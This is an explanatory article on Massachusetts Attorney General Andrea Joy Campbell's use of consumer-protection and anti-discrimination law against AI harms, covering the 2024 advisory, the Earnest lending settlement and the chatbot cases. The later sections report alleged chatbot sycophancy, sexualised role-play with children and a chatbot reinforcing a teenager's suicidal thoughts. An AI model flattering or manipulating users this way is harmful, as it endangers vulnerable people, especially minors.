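# Andrea Joy Campbell and the enforcement of existing law against AI harms in Massachusetts

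## Campbell's office and the April 2024 advisory on AI

Andrea Joy Campbell, a Democrat, has been Attorney General of Massachusetts since January 2023. As the state's chief law officer, she enforces many of its laws, including those on consumer protection, discrimination and data security. Campbell holds that these laws apply to anyone who builds, sells or uses artificial intelligence (AI), even though legislators wrote them before modern AI existed. Her office made this argument in an advisory on 16 April 2024. The law firm Orrick described the advisory as the first guidance to businesses on AI from any state attorney general (*Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance*, 2024).

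Campbell is a lawyer who worked for Governor Deval Patrick before she joined the Boston City Council in January 2016. She was council president from 2018 to 2020, finished third in the 2021 mayoral primary, and was elected attorney general in 2022. She won a second term on 3 November 2026 with about 66% of the vote. NewBostonPost's *Massachusetts Democrats Sweep Statewide Office Races* (2026) reported that voters kept every Democrat in statewide office that day. In 2016, she and Ayanna Pressley, then a fellow councillor, introduced an ordinance to stop employers from using credit scores against job applicants and staff. Like her later work on AI, the proposal dealt with computed scores that could affect a person's employment, though there is no evidence that it led to that work.

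### What the Attorney General can do under Chapter 93A

Most of Campbell's power over AI companies comes from Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act. Section 2 of the act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce, terms that Orrick calls loosely defined. The act can therefore cover products that its drafters did not foresee, but companies are less sure in advance what it forbids.

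A case usually begins with a demand for documents. Under *Section 6*, an attorney general needs only to believe, not prove, that a company is breaking the act to demand its records and take testimony under oath, on at least ten days' notice. The company can ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside. Ignoring it can cost up to $5,000, according to the entry for *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 93A, § 7* in the SLIHCQ Database, a catalogue of state laws. Selling defective or unsafe software may be an unfair act in itself, since the court in *In re Civil Investigative Demand No. 2016-CPD-50*, a dispute over a demand for documents about safety problems with Glock handguns, treated that principle as well established for products.

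If the office sues, *Section 4* applies. The attorney general must normally give the company five days' notice and a chance to talk before suing. The court can issue an injunction and order the company to return money or property that customers lost. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, but only if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law. A company that later violates the injunction faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each breach.

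Many cases never become lawsuits. Section 5 allows the attorney general to accept an assurance of discontinuance instead, which is a written promise to stop a practice. The office files the promise in court, but no judge decides whether the company broke the law. The company may also agree to pay restitution or the cost of the investigation. The attorney general can reopen the matter at any time, and a breach of the promise is prima facie evidence of a violation, which means it proves the violation unless the company rebuts it. Campbell's 2025 settlement with the lender Earnest took this form.

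Campbell can also write regulations that interpret the ban, as long as they do not contradict the rules and decisions of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts. These regulations are binding, and in *LimoLiner v. Dattco*, a dispute over vehicle repairs, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that breaking one automatically violates Chapter 93A. Consumers can also sue under Section 9 of the act, and businesses can sue under Section 11.

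### The text of the advisory

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office addressed its *Attorney General Advisory* to developers, suppliers and users of AI. The office acknowledged that AI has no settled definition and used the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. That order defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. The office added generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video. The advisory therefore covers a lender's scoring model as well as a chatbot. The exact definition matters little, because the office's general consumer regulations, *940 CMR 3.00* (2014), apply to any "product", which they define to include intangible goods and services.

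The advisory also addresses the claim that AI systems are a "black box", meaning that even their makers do not know exactly how they reach their results. Campbell's office used this claim against suppliers, who might hope to argue that they cannot answer for what they cannot see. The office wrote that suppliers promise their systems are accurate and fair while saying they cannot explain them, and go on selling them "knowing these shortfalls". The wording is probably deliberate, because Chapter 93A penalties depend on what a company knew or should have known. The office also cited *American Shooting Sports Council v. Attorney General*, a 1999 decision of the state's high court. Under that decision, selling a product that fails basic performance standards is especially likely to be unfair when an ordinary user cannot detect the fault. Faults are particularly hard to detect in an opaque model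 that a bank or landlord runs out of the customer's sight.

The office then named six kinds of conduct that it considers unfair or deceptive, each with a regulation behind it.

| Conduct | Regulation (940 CMR) | The office's example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely advertising an AI system's quality, value or usability | 3.02(2) | Claiming a function that the system lacks |
| Supplying a system that is defective, unusable or impractical for its advertised purpose | 3.02(4)(d) | Suppliers must ensure that a system performs as intended |
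| Misrepresenting its reliability, manner of performance, safety or condition | 3.05(1) | Calling a system fully automated when people do part of the work; untested claims that it matches human accuracy or is free from bias |
| Selling or using a system in breach of warranty | 3.01 and 3.08(2) | A system that works in testing but is not robust enough for real use |
| Misrepresenting audio or video of a person to draw someone into a deal or obtain personal information | 3.05(1) | Deepfakes, voice cloning and chatbots in the service of fraud |
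| Breaking Massachusetts laws that protect public health, safety or welfare | 3.16(3) | None |

Of these six, the misrepresentation rule, 3.05(1), is the strongest because it applies to AI as written. It covers any claim with a capacity or tendency to deceive buyers in a material respect, including by leaving something out, and it expressly mentions reliability, safety and manner of performance.

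The rule on defective products, 3.02(4)(d) of the regulations, is a worse fit because it is part of a ban on bait and switch, the trick of advertising one product in order to sell another. It treats delivery of a defective item as a sign that the first sale was not in good faith, so it does not create a general duty to supply software that works. Campbell's office would do better to rely on Section 2 itself, the 1999 decision and the handgun ruling. Both decisions treat supplying a bad product as a possible unfair act without relying on the bait-and-switch rule.

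The warranty rule raises a different difficulty because businesses sell many AI systems to other businesses. In *Knapp Shoes, Inc. v. Sylvania Shoe Manufacturing Corporation* (1994), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, held that 3.08(2) gives no basis for liability in contract disputes between businesses. That case was a private suit rather than an action by the attorney general, but a software vendor with only corporate customers would surely still cite it.

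For the sixth kind, the office quoted a shortened version of the regulation. The full text of 3.16(3) covers laws for public health, safety or welfare that are also "intended to provide the consumers of this Commonwealth protection", and the omitted words can decide a case. *Consumer protection* (2024), a report published a month before the advisory, describes a ruling about a hotel that had removed guests. The court held that the relevant section of the innkeepers' statute was not a consumer protection law, so breaking it would not automatically violate Chapter 93A. It added that obeying the section would not automatically protect the hotel either.

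### How the other laws feed into Chapter 93A

The advisory also covers two further Massachusetts laws and some federal ones, and the strength of their connection to Chapter 93A varies.

Section 6 of Chapter 93H, the law on securing personal information and reporting data breaches, authorises the attorney general to sue over violations through Section 4 of Chapter 93A. Under Chapter 93H, AI companies must give personal data going into their systems the same safeguards as personal data anywhere else, and they have the same duty to notify after a breach.

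Chapter 151B is the state's law against discrimination. Campbell's office reads it to forbid developers, suppliers and users from deploying technology with the purpose or the effect of disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. The word "effect" extends this to disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule or model produces markedly worse results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The office cited *Lopez v. Commonwealth* (2012), in which the high court read the statute to cover practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The office said only that a violation of 151B "may" also be an unfair or deceptive act under Chapter 93A. The hotel ruling is relevant here because this link depends on 3.16(3). A court would first have to accept that the part of 151B at issue protects consumers, which is easier to argue for a borrower than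 for someone looking for work.

Under 3.16(4), violating the FTC Act, the Federal Consumer Credit Protection Act or other federal consumer protection statutes also violates Chapter 93A. State attorneys general can also enforce some federal financial law directly. The office gave the example of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice giving the specific reasons. The office stressed that this applies even when a model made the decision, so it isn't enough to tell applicants that an algorithm declined them.

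### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and its brochure promises that the tool is "free from bias". The firm has never tested it. A retail chain buys the tool, relying on the brochure. Over a year of using it, the chain interviews 60 of 200 male applicants and 30 of 200 equally qualified women.

The seller is the first at risk of liability, arguably before anyone applies. The office lists an untested claim of freedom from bias among its examples under 3.05(1), which covers claims that could deceive buyers. Once the interview figures come out, the brochure also looks like false advertising under 3.02(2). The promise may be an express warranty too, since the regulations require no formal words for one, but *Knapp Shoes* is an obstacle because the buyer is a business. The seller might argue that it was merely careless, and a Massachusetts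 judge did rule, in a case over surgery, that an unfair or deceptive act requires more than negligence. That ruling might excuse a failure to test, but it is a much weaker defense for a seller that advertised something it could have known only by testing.

The penalty would depend on how a court counted violations, which Section 4 leaves open. If 40 employers bought the tool after reading the brochure and the court counted each sale as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, plus costs and any money the court ordered the firm to return. The figure would be very different if the court counted every copy of the brochure instead.

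The retailer made no claim to anyone, so it is exposed mainly under Chapter 151B. It used a selection method that passed men at twice the rate of equally qualified women. The brochure may show that the retailer meant no harm, but disparate impact does not depend on intent. The retailer could still try to prove that the tool measures something the job requires. Campbell's office might add a Chapter 93A claim through 3.16(3), though the claim would be weak because a job applicant is not buying anything. Both companies would also have to consider Chapter 93H if the applicants' personal information leaked.

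The office's reading would also apply Chapter 151B to the seller, since the advisory lists developers and suppliers along with users. The office cited no case in which a court had held a software vendor liable on that basis.

### Reception and legal weight

The advisory created no new law, as lawyers noted when writing about it for their clients. Pierce Atwood's *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence* said its central purpose was to warn that existing law applies to AI. Manatt's *Massachusetts Attorney General Issues Advisory on Artificial Intelligence* gave a similar summary. A note on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, was more favourable, calling the advisory a leading example of how attorneys general intend to use older laws while new ones are being developed.

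Advocates welcomed the advisory. The National Consumer Law Center, which republished the office's press release as NCLC (2024), expected enforcement to protect people from models that affect their access to housing, credit or public benefits. A lawyer at Greater Boston Legal Services said that automated decisions often misjudge whether the group's clients can repay a loan or maintain a tenancy. The president of the state's AFL-CIO, the union federation, called the advisory the first of "much-needed guidance". Campbell's office collected these statements for its own announcement, so they are hardly a representative sample of opinion. They did include one from a business group, the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, whose president wanted businesses to be able to follow the law "in a predictable fashion". News From The States' *As state leans in on artificial intelligence* contrasted Campbell's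 caution with the enthusiasm of Governor Maura Healey, who had set up an AI task force two months earlier and was seeking $100 million for applied AI.

The advisory would hardly bind a court. The legislature gave the attorney general power to make rules and regulations, and an advisory is neither. A judge would ask whether the conduct breaks Section 2 or one of the cited regulations, and could disagree with the office on either. The office is also inconsistent about the six kinds of conduct, which are unfair or deceptive in the advisory but "may be considered" so in the press release.

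Campbell's office can issue binding rules, as it did on hidden fees. It proposed those regulations in 2023 and published the final version, 940 CMR 38.00 (2025), in March 2025. They took effect on 2 September that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Attorney General's office regulation on combatting hidden, surprise, or unnecessary fees*. They even cover the volume and speed of spoken disclosures. Nothing in the AI advisory is as exact. An AI company can learn from it that making an untested claim is risky, but not how much testing would be enough.

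The advisory probably matters most because it gives companies notice. Campbell used the word "notice" when she published it and said her office "intends to enforce these laws accordingly". Civil penalties require that a company knew or should have known of the violation, so a seller that advertises its system as unbiased after April 2024 will find it harder to claim ignorance.

Some of the federal material in the advisory is out of date. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but this barely affects the state-law argument. The order supplied only a definition, which it had taken from a federal statute, and the Massachusetts regulations apply without it. The FTC blog posts that the office cited were staff commentary and were never binding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 circular on adverse action notices carried more authority, but it too was an interpretation.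 The duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and its implementing rule, Regulation B, and would remain in force without the circular.

A change in formal federal law would be more serious. Section 2 requires Massachusetts courts to be guided by how the FTC and the federal courts interpret the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and it forbids state regulations that conflict with their rules and decisions. Because "guided" is weaker than "bound", state courts could arguably keep treating a false claim about AI as deceptive even if the federal government lost interest. Campbell would have less room to write a new AI regulation that conflicted with a federal rule.

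Oregon's attorney general published guidance in December 2024, and California's and New Jersey's followed in January 2025, with New Jersey's addressing algorithmic discrimination. By July 2026, PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) was warning compliance teams that a company can draw scrutiny without breaking any AI-specific statute. Massachusetts legislators still want such a statute. Ryan (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, that they were seeking the strictest state-level AI safeguards in the country.

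## The 2025 settlement with Earnest over AI lending models

Nearly fifteen months after the advisory, Campbell's office settled with Earnest Operations LLC, a student lender, over the models it used to approve and price loans. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, change how it lends and report to the office on its progress, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General, 10 July 2025). The office filed the settlement, an assurance of discontinuance, in Suffolk County Superior Court. Earnest denied every allegation, and no judge ruled on any of them.

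### How Earnest decided on applications

Earnest, formed in 2013, makes private student loans and refinances existing ones, and it made personal loans until 2020. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its automated underwriting (deciding whether to lend, and at what price) generally had three stages, with different models at different times. The first, "prescreen decline", could end an application before the applicant finished submitting it. The second was "quick decline", also called "quick score". Both relied partly on knockout rules, fixed conditions that an applicant must meet to avoid automatic refusal. The third was the "risk score". The models' scores came with a recommendation to approve or refuse and, for an approval, an interest rate.

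Employees could then depart from the recommendation. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or credit committee to approve any exception, but the office alleged that until 2018, underwriters overrode the models at their own discretion when deciding both approvals and prices.

### The allegations

The office's first complaint was about those overrides, and it could have made the same complaint about a bank that used no models. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to weigh them and no standard way to record why they made exceptions. Some assumed that certain degrees and jobs predicted a high income, so an applicant at a top law firm could get a cheaper loan than their score justified. A single manual adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold. The office cited internal messages about individual underwriters'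 biases and alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes.

The next allegation concerned the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with a college. Earnest's refinancing model gave weight to this rate until 13 September 2017. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points, which affected their approval rates and loan terms.

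Suppose, as an invented example of how such a variable can work, that two applicants have the same income, debts and repayment record, and each scores 640 points. The lender adds up to 60 points for the applicant's college, less 4 for each percentage point of the college's default rate, and approves anyone who reaches 660. The first applicant's college has a default rate of 3%, which adds 48 points, so the lender approves that applicant with 688. The second applicant's college has a rate of 12%, which adds only 12 points, so the lender refuses that applicant with 652. The two applicants get different decisions only because of how other people repaid their loans.

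Suppose all applicants have those same finances. Only those from colleges with a default rate of 10% or less will reach 660. If 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 200 Black applicants attended such colleges, the lender approves 80% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The approval rate for Black applicants is then five-eighths of the rate for White applicants, even though the lender never considered race.

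A gap like this would not by itself have proved disparate impact, even under the federal test that applied at the time. The lender could defend the variable by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. In the example, the dispute would be over whether a college's default rate predicts anything that the applicant's own finances do not. The public document has too little information to settle this for Earnest, since it gives no approval rates by group, no number of Massachusetts applicants affected and no measure of how well the Cohort Default Rate predicted default.

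The third practice, which lasted longer, was a knockout rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card at the prescreen stage. Earnest used it until 30 June 2023. The office worded this claim more cautiously, alleging only that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. The claim might have failed in court, because Regulation B, which implements ECOA, has long allowed lenders to consider immigration status. The office's best argument was probably that Earnest refused these applicants before assessing whether they could repay.

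The allegations about adverse action notices were stronger. An employee who refused an application had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and various versions of the menu left out some or all of the educational variables that the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another, so an applicant whose college had lowered their score might get a notice that gave a different reason. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to give a specific one. The application then went to an employee who could not see why the underwriting model had refused it. An investigator can check these claims without statistics about race by comparing the notice with the inputs that lowered the score.

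The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. Company policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was lawful, but the officer never received a written certification.

Finally, the office alleged that Earnest designed the model for its newer student loan product, launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model could have continued the effects of the old overrides and college scores after Earnest stopped using them, though the office published no results from the model showing that it did. This allegation is the most relevant to modern machine learning, where models often learn from past decisions.

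### What Earnest agreed to do

The $2.5 million went to the state, and Campbell could decide how to use it, including whether to pass some of it to consumers. The sum equals the maximum penalty for 500 violations of Chapter 93A, at $5,000 each, but the assurance does not call it a penalty or explain how the two sides arrived at it.

Earnest promised that no current or future model would use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank as an input. It also agreed not to bring back the green-card rule in any form, and not to ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. The allegations do not mention any such requests for access.

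Earnest must test its models and knockout rules for compliance with fair-lending law every year, and again after certain events, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. An internal oversight team is responsible for the tests, and staff can report concerns about bias to it without repercussions. The company must also keep an inventory of every underwriting model, with its algorithm, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. It must document each underwriting decision and keep the record for four years. For every applicant, it must record the model's inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct how Earnest reached a refusal, which the company's own employees sometimes could not do.

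Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for adverse action notices and that it can check each reason on each notice. The assurance does not define "interpretable". It also sets no limit on how far approval rates may differ between groups before Earnest must change a model, so the company must test every year without knowing exactly what counts as failing.

Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance, up to 90 more to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the attorney general's office. It must then report annually for three years. In return, the office gave up its civil claims over Earnest's past conduct. Borrowers and other government agencies can still bring their own.

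### How much weight the settlement can bear

In the press release, Campbell referred to "Earnest's failure to comply" with the law, which was her accusation and not a finding. The headline also blamed "AI use", but the assurance defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest uses for automated underwriting decisions. That includes the refinancing model that used the Cohort Default Rate. The model began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand. Earnest stopped using the rate more than six years before the advisory.

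The age of the conduct might have mattered in court. In *Commonwealth v. Credit Acceptance Corporation*, a case about debt-collection calls, a Massachusetts court rejected the argument that the attorney general cannot sue over violations that a company has already stopped. But even the attorney general generally has only four years to sue under Massachusetts consumer protection law. Unless the two sides had agreed to suspend that deadline, Earnest could have argued that the claims about the Cohort Default Rate, and probably those about the overrides, came too late.

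Lawyers who advise lenders took the settlement seriously. Metrey's *No AI Law?* (2025) called it a roadmap for what regulators expect of automated lending. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* ranked Massachusetts among the first states to require both a payment and extensive changes in a disparate-impact case. But the attorney general's office had used the same kind of settlement against software sellers before. Under Campbell's predecessor, Maura Healey, it obtained assurances from two companies whose tenant-screening software allegedly let landlords screen out people with government housing vouchers, as State AG Report's *AG Healey Settles With Housing Software Companies over Alleged Discrimination* described.

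### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government was already moving away from disparate-impact enforcement when Earnest settled. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). It issued the final rule on 22 April 2026 with few changes. By then, the bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or enforcing fair-lending law, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes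 Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The new text, which took effect on 21 July 2026, rejects that test. A lender that uses a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it designed or applied the criterion as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. In the invented example, the 30-point gap in approval rates would no longer be enough for a claim under the rule. Someone would have to show that the lender chose the college score to disadvantage Black applicants.

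The legal dispute is about what Congress meant in ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of an action as well as to the actor's mindset. The CFPB argues that ECOA's text does not support disparate-impact claims. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* disputes this, and adds that congressional committee reports endorsed the effects test in the 1970s. Congress has amended the law several times since without removing that test. The history supports NCLC's argument better than the text does, because "on the basis of" does not obviously refer to consequences.

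Two lawsuits aim to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule. Written arguments in that case run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by lawyers for the lending industry, who think the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB in the end. The second suit began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Its plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

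### Whether the Massachusetts theory survives

The new rule changes only federal law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) told lenders that state laws on disparate impact remain in force, and NCLC also sees no preemption. But several claims against Earnest relied on ECOA and used Chapter 93A to bring the federal violation into state law, so the rule affects each allegation differently.

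| Allegation | Dates given | Legal basis | Effect of the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided overrides | Until 2018 | Chapter 93A alone | None directly |
| Cohort Default Rate | Until 13 September 2017 | ECOA through Chapter 93A, and Chapter 93A directly | Removes the rule's support for the ECOA claim unless the lender intended to discriminate |
| Green-card rule | Until 30 June 2023 | ECOA through Chapter 93A, and Chapter 93A directly | Weakens the ECOA claim, which relied on a risk of disparate outcomes |
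| Inaccurate notices | None | ECOA through Chapter 93A, and Chapter 93A directly | None, since the CFPB left the notice requirements alone |
| No testing for disparate impact | None | Chapter 93A alone | Weakens it, since the office cited fair-lending laws such as ECOA |

Student loans are among the loans most exposed to the change. The federal Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, but it does not cover unsecured loans. Chapter 151B has a similar gap. Its mortgage lending provision covers race, but its main provision on other credit lists sex, gender identity, marital status, age and sexual orientation, and not race. This may be why the office did not use Chapter 151B against Earnest.

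The state's public accommodation law covers race, and the state's high court read it broadly in *Local Finance Co. v. Mass. Commn. Against Discrimination*, a 1968 case about a loan company. But the court ruled three years before the US Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the employment case behind the effects test, so the Massachusetts decision probably doesn't settle whether a neutral credit model can violate the law.

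Campbell could instead argue that a model with unjustified racial effects is unfair under Chapter 93A, as her office did in part against Earnest. Massachusetts courts look to interpretations of the FTC Act for guidance on unfairness, and the CFPB's view of ECOA is not one of them. A lender would reply that a practice can hardly be unfair if the main federal law on credit discrimination permits it. The settlement did not resolve that question, so the state theory remains available, but for race and unsecured loans it now depends heavily on an argument that Campbell's office has yet to win in court.

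### Lenders' objections

The industry's fullest case against state disparate impact rules is a lawsuit over the rule New Jersey adopted in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association filed it on 3 September 2026, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability under the rule is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. It also objects that challengers can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that the lender must prove that no less discriminatory method existed. It adds that members cannot recover the cost of checking every underwriting and pricing tool, and that federal law overrides the rule. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote.

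The objection about race has some force, since a lender that tests its model by race and then changes it has acted on racial data. But dropping a college's default rate changes the score for every applicant, regardless of race, and Earnest's assurance sets no target for any group's approval rate. The complaint about census figures does not apply to Earnest either, because the company has to test its own models. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss, especially for a small lender, although some of the work is unavoidable because a lender must trace a refusal to particular inputs to write the specific notice that ECOA still requires.

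Supporters of disparate impact claims also point out that discriminatory intent is hard to find in a model. The National Fair Housing Alliance warned in *NFHA Sues CFPB ECOA Rule Change* that the federal rule makes harm from lenders' algorithms more likely. Rouzer cited figures showing that lenders in 2023 refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to White applicants, regardless of credit score and income. Those figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from algorithms, and none concern student loans.

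### Later Massachusetts action on algorithms

Campbell's later cases over algorithmic decisions include several about rent, which rely on antitrust law. She and eight other attorneys general are suing RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and several large landlords. They allege that the landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which its algorithms used to recommend rents to them and their competitors, keeping rents artificially high.

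Greystar, one of the landlords, agreed to a $7 million multistate settlement in November 2025. LivCor agreed to pay another $7 million in June 2026, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Secures $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Property Management Company Livcor* (2026). Massachusetts was to receive $649,842 of LivCor's payment, subject to court approval. LivCor had used the software for two Massachusetts buildings with about 1,541 apartments. It agreed to stop using any program that recommends rents based on competitors' private data, and to cooperate in the case against RealPage and the remaining landlords. That case was still under way in June.

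## Chatbots, children and the Meta case

In 2025, two coalitions of attorneys general, the second co-led by Campbell, wrote to the same 13 companies about their chatbots' conversations with users, particularly children. In October 2026 she joined other states in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company that Massachusetts had investigated. That August, Massachusetts had shared in a national settlement with Meta, which Campbell had sued over the design of Instagram. The Meta case was not about AI, but it raised the question of whether Chapter 93A covers the way a company designs its software, as any case against a chatbot maker would.

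### The letters of August and December 2025

The first letter, dated 25 August 2025, concerned sexualised conversations with children. Forty-four attorneys general, led by those of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina, sent it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). They addressed it to large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, and to makers of companion chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika.

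The letter's main evidence was a set of internal Meta documents. They showed that Meta had approved sexualised role-play with children as young as eight, according to *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025). PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reports that the letter also cited lawsuits against Google and Character.AI, including one alleging that a chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide. The signatories set aside other complaints about Meta's chatbots, such as false statements, but many of them meant to return to those, according to a footnote in the letter (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

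The second letter, of 9 December 2025, was broader and more demanding. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, Campbell led it with the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and West Virginia. Forty-two attorneys general signed it. It objected to "sycophantic" and "delusional" outputs. Sycophantic outputs seek the user's approval, for example by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", as quoted in Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs in face of Trump*. Delusional outputs are false or likely to mislead, a definition so wide that it would cover an ordinary factual mistake.

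PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) reported that the letter followed hospitalisations for psychosis and several deaths, including a murder-suicide and the suicides of teenagers in Florida and California. These were reported incidents, not court findings that a chatbot had caused the harm. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reported that the coalition wanted companies to adopt policies on harmful outputs, tell users who might have received them, and "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". The coalition asked for meetings and a commitment by 16 January 2026.

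Both letters gave companies notice but, unlike a formal demand for documents or a court order, could not compel them to do anything. Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition in Putting Meta, Google, and other A.I* (2025) used the word "notice" for the August letter. In Massachusetts, as with the 2024 advisory, that notice could later help Campbell seek civil penalties. The December letter tied its complaints to existing duties, including the duties to warn users of risks and avoid unfair or deceptive acts, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). A company that received the letter could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk, though it could still argue that it reasonably disagreed about the law.

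The attorneys general of California and Delaware got further than those who had only a letter to rely on. After the August letter, they met OpenAI and then wrote to its board, noting that its planned restructuring was "subject to review", as Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* reported. OpenAI needed to satisfy their offices, but not Campbell's, because it was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California.

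Character.AI made the most visible change of 2025 when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company called this an extraordinary step and "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It was already facing lawsuits and state investigations, so there is little basis for crediting the letters with the change.

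### The Character.AI investigation and bankruptcy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to chatbot "characters" that they or other users have created. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then opened investigations. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office confirmed its own in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

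No court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Kentucky had sued the company in January, and *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the suit as the first of its kind by a state. Other states, including Massachusetts, negotiated with the company over changes but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

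Two days later Campbell joined 38 other states and the District of Columbia in a 28-page notice to the Delaware bankruptcy court. Jared Rinehimer, who heads her office's Privacy and Responsible Technology Division, signed for Massachusetts, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). The states wrote that their investigations had found possible violations. The allegations, which remained unproven, included chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, sexual and violent content that reached minors, and misleading claims about safety.

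Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarised the nine conditions that the notice set for any buyer. The buyer would have to check ages by some means other than the birthdate a user types in, and restrict minors' open-ended chats. It would have to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, and add safeguards for users in crisis. Four conditions dealt with data: a privacy programme, advertising opt-outs that work across devices, no training on chats beyond what users had validly agreed to, and a chance for everyone to delete their data before a sale. The buyer would also have to end misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human. Character.AI had already restricted minors' chats, but the states objected that the restriction was voluntary, so a buyer could drop it.

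A notice of interest tells the court that the states have a stake in the case and reserves their right to object later, but it does not itself oppose a sale. A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, but a state can generally keep enforcing its consumer protection and safety laws. If the state wins money, it usually has to wait with the other creditors to collect it. It can also ask the judge to reject a sale or attach conditions to it.

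Federal bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when a company's privacy policy forbade its transfer. Either the sale must comply with the policy, or an independent privacy ombudsman must review it and the judge must approve it. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news digest. The states pointed to another sentence in the policy, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The two passages are hard to reconcile. The company could argue that the sentence is about everyday trade in data, and that users agreed to a transfer if the whole business changed owners. An ordinary user, and especially a child, would probably read it as a promise not to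 sell their chats.

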